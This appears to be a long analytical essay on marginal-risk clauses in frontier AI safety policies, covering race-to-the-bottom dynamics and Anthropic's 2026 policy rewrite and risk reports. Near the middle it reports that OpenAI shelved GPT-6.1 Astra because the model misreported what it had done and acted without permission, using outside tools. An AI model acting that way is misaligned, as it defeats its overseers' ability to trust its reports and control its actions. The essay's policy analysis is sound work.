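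The choice of test affects how companies behave before anyone is hurt. Lando and Schweizer (2021) found in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that the but-for test can leave every party careless. Suppose two developers could each prevent their own model from enabling an attack by spending $100 million on safeguards, and either unprotected model is enough to cause $1 billion in damage. If one developer is careful, the other would have to pay for the whole loss if it were careless, so safeguards are cheaper. But if one is careless, the damage could happen whatever the other does, so the but-for test makes the other pay nothing if it also skips the safeguards and saves $100 million. Both can therefore end up careless without having to compensate the victims.

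Lando and Schweizer prefer to divide the loss by averaging what each party adds across all possible combinations, a method known as the Shapley value. Two careless developers would then owe $500 million each, and each would be better off buying the safeguards whatever the other did. For the three developers at 80%, the method averages the 80 points a developer adds alone, the 16 it adds to one other and the 3.2 it adds to two others. Each is then responsible for about 33 of the 99.2 points, compared with only 3.2 under the marginal calculation.

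## Whether the clauses drive safeguards down to the laxest developer

The estimates so far assume that the rival's safeguards stay the same when the developer relaxes its own. But the rival may have a similar clause, and each decision to relax raises the baseline risk for the next one. So even if lowering safeguards once would be safe, they could keep falling.

### Three developers and one rule

Suppose developers A, B and C sell equally capable models, and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year. A's and B's safeguards let through 5% of them, and C's let through 50%. All three follow a rule that a developer may weaken its safeguards only if they stay more protective than the laxest developer's.

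| | A lets through | B lets through | C lets through | Total requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% | 50% | 600 |
| A relaxes | 49% | 5% | 50% | 1,040 |
| B follows | 49% | 49% | 50% | 1,480 |

A and B now let through almost ten times as many dangerous requests as before without breaking the rule. If C later removed its filters altogether, A and B could let through 99% of them.

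The table assumes that blocked users give up. Suppose instead that every user blocked by A or B tries C once, and C blocks half of them at random. Before A and B relax, 525 of the 1,000 users at each of those two companies get help from either their own company or C. Afterwards 745 do, because they now have a real chance of getting past A or B as well as C. The total across all three companies rises by 28%, from 1,550 to 1,990. Switching makes the damage from relaxing much smaller, but doesn't remove it unless C blocks nobody.

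The rule allows this slide but doesn't require it, so A and B also need a reason to relax their safeguards. Filters cost money and turn away legitimate biologists, who may take their business to a laxer company. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its public image after an accident.

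Safeguards could weaken even without a company like C. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, worries that two companies could each claim that the other is the reckless one. Suppose A and B both let through 5% at first, each overestimates the other's failures by two percentage points, and each is content to let through one point less than it thinks the other does. A thinks B lets through 7%, so it relaxes to 6%. B then thinks A lets through 8%, so it relaxes to 7%. After twenty moves, one of them lets through 25%, although both sincerely tried to stay the stricter company. Williams and colleagues expect companies to make this kind of error, since they may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

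Mowshowitz proposes a stricter condition to keep safeguards from falling to the level of the laxest developer. A company could relax its safeguards only if its model were no more capable than its rival's and it kept every protection the rival has, plus more. A trusted third party would judge whether the company met both requirements.

### What would stop the slide

A limit on total risk stops A and B only if it is measured from a fixed starting point. If each decision may raise the current total by up to 10%, A and B can take turns relaxing their safeguards and reach 49% in ten decisions. If the total may never exceed the original 600 by more than 10%, they must stop at 8% each. OpenAI's condition that total risk must not "meaningfully" rise could work either way, because it does not say whether earlier relaxations count.

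| Limit on A and B | Most that each may let through | Total requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stricter than C | 49% | 1,480 |
| Also raise the current total by no more than 10% per decision | 49%, after ten decisions | 1,480 |
| Also keep the total within 10% of its original level | 8% | 660 |
| Also never let through more than 10% of requests | 10% | 700 |
| C's model is too weak to count as comparable | 5% | 600 |

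A fixed floor under the safeguards, such as the 10% limit in the table, is the simplest protection. A and B can check it without knowing anything about C, and it holds however careless C becomes. But somebody has to choose the number in advance, and a badly chosen floor could preserve filters that no longer stop anyone.

If C's model has not reached the dangerous capability, A and B cannot cite it, and they cannot cite each other because their safeguards are equally strong. That protection may not last long. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months, so a model that lacks the capability in January may have it by summer.

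C might also be capable but tiny. If only ten dangerous requests a year reach it, the three companies let through 105 in total. If A and B then relax to 49%, the total rises to 985, more than nine times as high. OpenAI's clause has no condition about a rival's size, so only its test on total risk would prevent this.

### Sudden cascades and slow erosion

Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways standards could fall. In a cascade, a single defector sets off a rapid decline. Suppose all three developers start by letting through 5% of requests, for a total of 150 a year. C loosens its safeguards to win customers and lets through 50%. Within weeks A and B follow to 49%, which raises the yearly total to 1,480.

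Safeguards can weaken even if no developer defects. If each of the three developers lets through one percentage point more every quarter, each goes from 5% to 17% in three years, and the total rises from 150 requests to 510. No single decision adds more than ten requests, so each company could truthfully call its own contribution small, and a test with 30 requests could not reliably distinguish 5% from 6%.

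A cascade is easier to notice than gradual erosion. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, and Williams and colleagues think a dramatic fall in standards would be more likely to provoke a public backlash. Governments might still have too little time to respond, so a fixed floor or a compulsory waiting period would help. A waiting period would do little against erosion, because each step looks harmless unless someone considers the steps together.

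Safeguards can also weaken from one company to the next without any announcement. Williams and colleagues point out that if Meta accepts lighter protection for a model because of the model's benefits, companies that compare themselves with Meta could lower their own safeguards.

### What formal models of AI races add

The best-known model of such competition is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a transformative AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. In the model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

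That last result is awkward for marginal-risk clauses, which require a developer to find out how capable its rivals are. A company that learns it is barely ahead may cut corners to keep its lead. But ignorance is also risky, since a developer may overrate its rival. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

The race model also fits some dangers better than others. In it, only the winner's safety matters, which is reasonable for a race to build an AI that could escape control. It fits misuse less well, because any AI model on sale can help an attacker, not just the winner's.

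Later work suggests that a race to the bottom isn't inevitable. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that the result depends on how soon a team can win the race. If it can be won soon, teams that ignore safety tend to do better than the others, to society's detriment. Under other conditions, private and public interests coincide, and regulating everyone may not help.

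### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic gave the fullest defence of conditional promises in February 2026, when it replaced its policy. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company warned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said responsible developers would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research.

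Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explains the reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The essay reproduces the escape clause that METR suggested in 2023, which was much stricter than the later clauses. A developer could continue only if it believed that its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks, and only after it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It also had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

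Karnofsky now thinks this language was based on too much confidence in capability tests. The assumption was that a model would cross a clear line at which a company could prove the danger and persuade governments to act. In practice, there is a wide grey zone in which a company can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if a company stopped work in this grey zone, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

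Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND that found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to reach that standard alone might have to stop developing models for years.

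The other half of the argument is about honesty. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, consider three things Anthropic could have done:

1. Keep its promise to pause and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
2. Keep the promise and use its escape clause when the time came. This would give it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.
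3. Drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the last option, because a promise that a company won't keep misleads people who rely on it. Their objection to the escape clause applies to every marginal-risk clause. A developer that can relax its safeguards only by finding that this would add little risk has a strong motive to find that. Strict thresholds distort judgement too, since a company that must pause after declaring its model dangerous has a motive not to call it dangerous.

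Mowshowitz also argues that a clause could deter recklessness. If C knows that A and B will match any cut in its safeguards, it gains fewer customers by making one. A and B would also have to acknowledge their changes publicly, which would draw attention to C's behaviour. This works only if C expects a response and cares about it. If C cuts its safeguards anyway and A and B follow, the public is left with three unprotected models. Mowshowitz also warns that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse when it doesn't apply, especially when the competitor is well behind.

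These arguments justify different amounts of relaxation. The argument about falling behind is strongest against a requirement that would stop a company's work for months or years, and much weaker against filters that are already running. Anthropic reports that its strengthened safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and it kept them when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Replies to the collective-action argument

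Every developer can use the same argument at once. Developers A and B can each say that they are careful and that C, which is less careful, will lead if they hold back. If both loosen their safeguards for this reason, the world loses two careful developers and still has C. Karnofsky answers that the race isn't a coordination problem, since some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That may well be true of C, but it doesn't explain why A and B should loosen their safeguards towards C's when they could promise each other to keep them.

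A conditional promise can also strengthen safeguards. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's new commitment to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. In the example, a rule like that would move A's and B's safeguards towards those of the strictest developer.

Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal, because a company that gives up revenue shows that it believes its own warnings. This might have pushed governments to solve the problem for everyone. They doubt that a company would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable in a published report and then justified the release anyway. Losing the signal troubles them less than it might, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and its old policy excused it from pausing if competitors were lax.

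The signal's usefulness would depend on politics, which changed during 2026. In February, Anthropic described a climate hostile to regulation. By September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had joined calls for slower development and stronger safety measures. A pause by one developer is less likely to look like a false alarm when the industry's leaders are publicly asking for a slowdown.

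One can also accept the whole argument and reply that a company that says only rules for everyone can solve the problem should campaign hard for those rules. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has taken some steps but has done less than its own argument implies it should.

### Whether developers have used the clauses

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have openly invoked a marginal-risk clause. This is only weak evidence that the clauses are harmless, because the oldest broad version dates from October 2024 and a developer applying a comparative threshold has no exception to announce. A company can also rewrite its policy instead of using the exception, as Anthropic did.

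A developer might even ignore its own policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a launch. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with High cyber capability. The group says that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. If the group is right, safeguards can slip even without pressure from a laxer rival.

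The evidence of imitation is mixed. Six developers began comparing themselves with competitors within about seven months. They may have copied one another or responded separately to the same pressure. But Google DeepMind later dropped the line that tied its protocols to what other organizations do.

After Anthropic's rewrite, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. No general retreat is visible so far. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, ranks Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. Rankings are a crude measure of retreat, since a company can rise because others got worse, and the index covers far more than safety frameworks. Still, if Anthropic's change had led companies in general to weaken their commitments,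 more of them would probably have cited it.

Companies also seem to copy restraint. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model to selected companies because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two days later that OpenAI was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, though OpenAI may have planned this anyway. In September, OpenAI again started with a limited group when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

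OpenAI's behaviour that summer is the best evidence against an automatic race to the bottom. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, in addition to the two-week training pause, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It said that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

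Then, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

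OpenAI gave up a more capable product while its rivals kept releasing models, so competition does not always force a company to launch. The case is weaker evidence about misuse filters. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly matched the public's. A filter against biological weapons protects the public but annoys some customers, so keeping one is a harder test of restraint. OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, and a rival's product would not make the dangers it found harmless.

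These cases can't show how often safeguards fall because of a rival. Companies publicize restraint and have good reason to keep quiet about relaxation, so even a long list of cases of restraint would be a biased sample. Sending the same dangerous requests to every major model each month would be more informative. If a rival released a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, and other companies' hacking filters then weakened but their biological filters didn't, the clauses or the pressure behind them would be a likely cause.

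## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and its procedure for marginal-risk decisions

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for its future models but kept the right to lower them if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises a smaller set of safeguards whatever its rivals do. It promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them too, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

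The promises in Anthropic's old policy were weaker than they looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed an exception if rivals were lax, which made every promise conditional. Many people still believed that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the company didn't correct them.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been the latest version in early December.

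### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

In the policy, Anthropic names four dangers. For each, it lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan, whatever rivals do | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as today's ASL-3 filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
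| Help with novel weapons for well-resourced teams | Apply the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against thieves backed by states |
| Misaligned AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
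| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own filters, and reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The first row sets a fixed minimum. In the running example, a rival's filters stop only 20% of dangerous biological requests, but Anthropic could not use that as a reason to weaken its own filters, because it promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now. In the last two rows, Anthropic promises mostly research and disclosure, and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before Anthropic uses or sells it.

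The table does not include hacking. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from version 3.0, along with an earlier reference to cyber operations, without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Version 3.4 doesn't restore them, so the policy has no floor for hacking filters like the one for biological filters.

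A rival's release does not change the thresholds themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which is a fixed baseline. The baseline for the AI research threshold also excludes rivals' latest products, because it is the pace of progress before AI contributed much.

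### The procedure for marginal-risk decisions

Anthropic can still cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead with a risky model, but it must do so in a Risk Report, a public assessment published every three to six months. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The procedure applies if Anthropic determines that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. The report must then cover four subjects:

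1. how Anthropic's current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
2. how those comparisons affected its risk assessment;
3. the benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including for its safety research and its influence on policy;
4. what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. Suppose again that existing models create a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 10.2%. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the high total risk, not just the 0.2-point increase, and explain why it was going ahead anyway.

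If twenty such releases raised the chance to 14%, readers could follow this baseline drift across successive reports, provided that Anthropic's estimates were sound. But the policy doesn't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop. Anthropic only has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, whereas OpenAI's clause at least forbids a meaningful increase in total risk.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

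The Trust's approval brings in people from outside the management, which OpenAI's clause does not require. Several features of the policy could weaken this check:

- **The trigger depends on Anthropic's own finding that the risk is high.** In Karnofsky's grey zone, where a company can prove neither high nor low risk, Anthropic might not have to publish the four analyses.
- **Nobody defines "major role".** If the executives decide that the comparison with rivals played only a minor part, they can approve the report themselves.
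- **The board can change the policy after only consulting the Trust.** It could therefore remove the Trust's right of approval without the Trust's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the company's October filing for its share offering as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.
- **Outside reviewers may comment too late.** They receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to respond, so the decision may come first. Anthropic says it will try to change this order.

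Anthropic must get an outside review only if it has significantly redacted a report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for AI research. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Requesting one before every marginal-risk decision would fix much of the problem with timing.

### When rivals' conduct binds Anthropic

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The first two concern highly capable models.

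| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
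| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A close race could easily fall outside the first two scenarios. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models. One competitor can make a strong argument that its model is safe, while the other publishes almost nothing. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks strong evidence about the secretive competitor. Anthropic may have to copy improvements that are easy to adopt, but neither scenario requires it to delay. Anthropic would also be most likely to argue from marginal risk in this situation.

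The rewrite also changed the effect of uncertainty. Under the earlier clause, doubt about a rival's safeguards was a reason for Anthropic to keep its own. Appendix A requires the stronger safeguards only once Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, so Anthropic doesn't have to adopt them while it is in doubt. This is a large change because outsiders can rarely verify how well a company protects a closed model.

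A single lax or secretive developer can therefore release Anthropic from its duty to match careful developers' stronger safeguards, which supports the objection about the laxest developer. But such a developer has no effect on the biological protections that Anthropic promises unconditionally.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. After readers asked for clarification, it stated explicitly in version 3.1, released in April 2026, that it is free to pause in such cases.

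### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that it dropped the promise to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its unconditional promises. Some people have also lost trust in the company's commitments, although Williams and Freund largely accept its reasons for the change.

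They found the promises about future security weaker too. Protection against theft by state-level attackers used to be a requirement for more advanced models, but is now only a recommendation to the industry.

The threshold for AI research also became harder to reach. The old policy's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.

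The timing was convenient for Anthropic, and it shows the danger of letting a company rewrite a rule just as the rule is about to apply. In its favour, Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its more capable models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published its report on Opus 4.6 the same day.

Williams and Freund approve of several other changes. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before anyone outside has access, and explain why the company went ahead. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way when version 3.0 came out. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists concrete but non-binding safety goals.

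They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain capability. Requiring board approval would close one gap in the marginal-risk procedure, because the board would vote regardless of how much the comparison with rivals had influenced the decision. They also object that Anthropic largely grades its own work, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

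### What the Risk Reports rest on

In the Risk Reports that METR has examined, Anthropic argued mainly from absolute risk. In February 2026, it argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported its case about misalignment with eight main claims, none of which is a comparison with competitors. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that known misalignment should do little harm.

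If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is low, it doesn't need to argue from marginal risk, and the special procedure doesn't apply. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used the procedure so far. Whether the risk is actually low therefore matters a lot, and outsiders have tested that conclusion three times.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

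In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August case on misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It did neither, and they didn't change any of their conclusions at its request. Reviews that a company can veto still can't give the public much assurance, because nobody outside would learn about the ones it blocked.

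METR had much more access for its third review, on automated research, which it published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research.

That threshold requires AI to have plausibly helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, one year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

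In August, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

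The estimate is too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's companion assessment estimated the recent pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted version.

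Few outsiders can check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting a future marginal-risk decision, since a comparison of its current and future models with its competitors' would contain the kind of information it least wants competitors to see. Its policy allows redactions to protect intellectual property.

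### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

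Allowing a forecast makes sense for an early warning, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind those scores is already done. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those pages could have missed the news.

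The determination does not require Anthropic to pause. Three consequences are fairly clear.

First, Anthropic's own plan for this threshold applies, including the security research, comprehensive logs and alignment tests. Anthropic has already completed part of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. Its goal was to at least match the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses, and it met that goal almost three months early. It had launched the planned security research projects by April.

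Second, the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027, must discuss whether Anthropic believes it meets its own recommendations for the industry. The recommendations at this threshold are very demanding. For instance, a developer should be able to argue that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard.

Third, outside review becomes harder to avoid, because Anthropic's plan for the threshold calls for at least one disinterested outside expert to review its findings.

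The consequences for Appendix A are less clear. Its first two scenarios depend on highly capable models, whereas Anthropic based its determination on a trend. A future model could count under the first scenario if it were imminent, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only in September. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

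### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly describes it as a delay to the model's release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models remain available.

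Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because it needed time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports him saying that the decision did not follow from a specific incident and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. These reasons are separate from the competitor commitments, since they concern Anthropic's own models and would apply whatever its rivals were doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral actions" and as a demonstration of its belief in the laws Amodei proposes.

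Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. This wait is the measure most relevant to the threshold Anthropic had just met, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next.

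The six-week delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage alone. In October, Mowshowitz read its share-offering filing as a sign that it would not slow the frontier by itself. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". Johnson reports that the delay may grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Still, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months, so six weeks is short by comparison, although a closed rival may be much closer. A delay of a year would be a far harder test of whether Anthropic will hold back while others continue.

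Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants new laws to slow it instead. According to Ortutay, one proposal would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This resembles the rule Anthropic gave up in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

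## Writing a clause that keeps an absolute limit

The law Amodei wants would tie safeguards to what a model can do, whereas a marginal-risk clause ties them partly to what rivals have done. One rule can include both, because the comparison with rivals shows whether a particular safeguard still prevents much harm, and an absolute limit sets how much total harm is too much.

British nuclear regulation combines an absolute limit with a test that weighs the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death below one in a million per plant-year counts as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit of one in ten thousand, an operator must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so it can argue that another safeguard would cost far too much for the little safety it adds. Above the upper limit, the operator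 can't use that argument.

### Three forms of the rule

A rule on relaxing safeguards could take any of three forms:

1. **Relative-only rule.** A developer may weaken its safeguards if this adds no more than a stated amount to the existing risk. OpenAI's clause is roughly of this kind, although it states no amount.
2. **Two-test rule.** Every release must add no more than the stated amount and must also leave total risk at or below a fixed ceiling.
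3. **Ceiling rule.** A developer may rely on the relative test only while total risk, including the proposed change, is at or below the ceiling. Above it, the developer must apply its full safeguards but may still release the model.

In the earlier example, a new model with weak safeguards raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 10% to 10.2%. If the same model with full safeguards would raise it only to 10.01%, weakening the safeguards adds 0.19 percentage points, or 19 expected deaths a year. The relative test allows up to 0.5 points.

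| Rule | Verdict if the ceiling is 8% | Verdict if the ceiling is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-only | Release with weaker safeguards | Release with weaker safeguards |
| Two-test | No release, even with full safeguards | Release with weaker safeguards |
| Ceiling | Release with full safeguards only | Release with weaker safeguards |

With a 12% ceiling, the three rules give the same result for the first ten releases like this one, which bring the total to 12%. The relative-only rule then allows the eleventh release and every later one with weaker safeguards. The two-test rule blocks the eleventh release. The ceiling rule allows it with full safeguards, which brings the total to 12.01%.

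Only the two-test rule forbids releases that take total risk past the ceiling, but it lets reckless companies stop careful ones from releasing models. If rivals have already pushed the total above the ceiling, a developer that follows the rule can't release anything, even a model with safeguards that adds 0.01 points of risk, while rivals not bound by the rule keep selling theirs.

The ceiling rule avoids this problem but offers a weaker guarantee. It stops developers from using the clause to push the total past the ceiling. However, a hundred fully protected releases would still add about a percentage point to the total, and a reckless outsider could add far more.

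A drafter could instead apply the absolute test to the developer's own model, with no credit for what rivals sell, much as the EU code does. Measured against the tools of 2023, the weakly protected model in this example might add nine points, so it would fail any limit below that. This version makes the relative test almost redundant, because a model that adds little when rivals are ignored will usually add even less when they are counted. It suits a drafter who wants no marginal-risk clause at all, but for one who does want a clause, the ceiling rule is the best of the three forms.

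Both ceilings and the probabilities in the table are assumptions. No calculation can produce the right ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that the public has to help decide which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable. A ceiling also needs a definition of the harm it covers. One candidate comes from the UK's National Risk Register, cited by the Forum, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

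### If nobody can measure total risk

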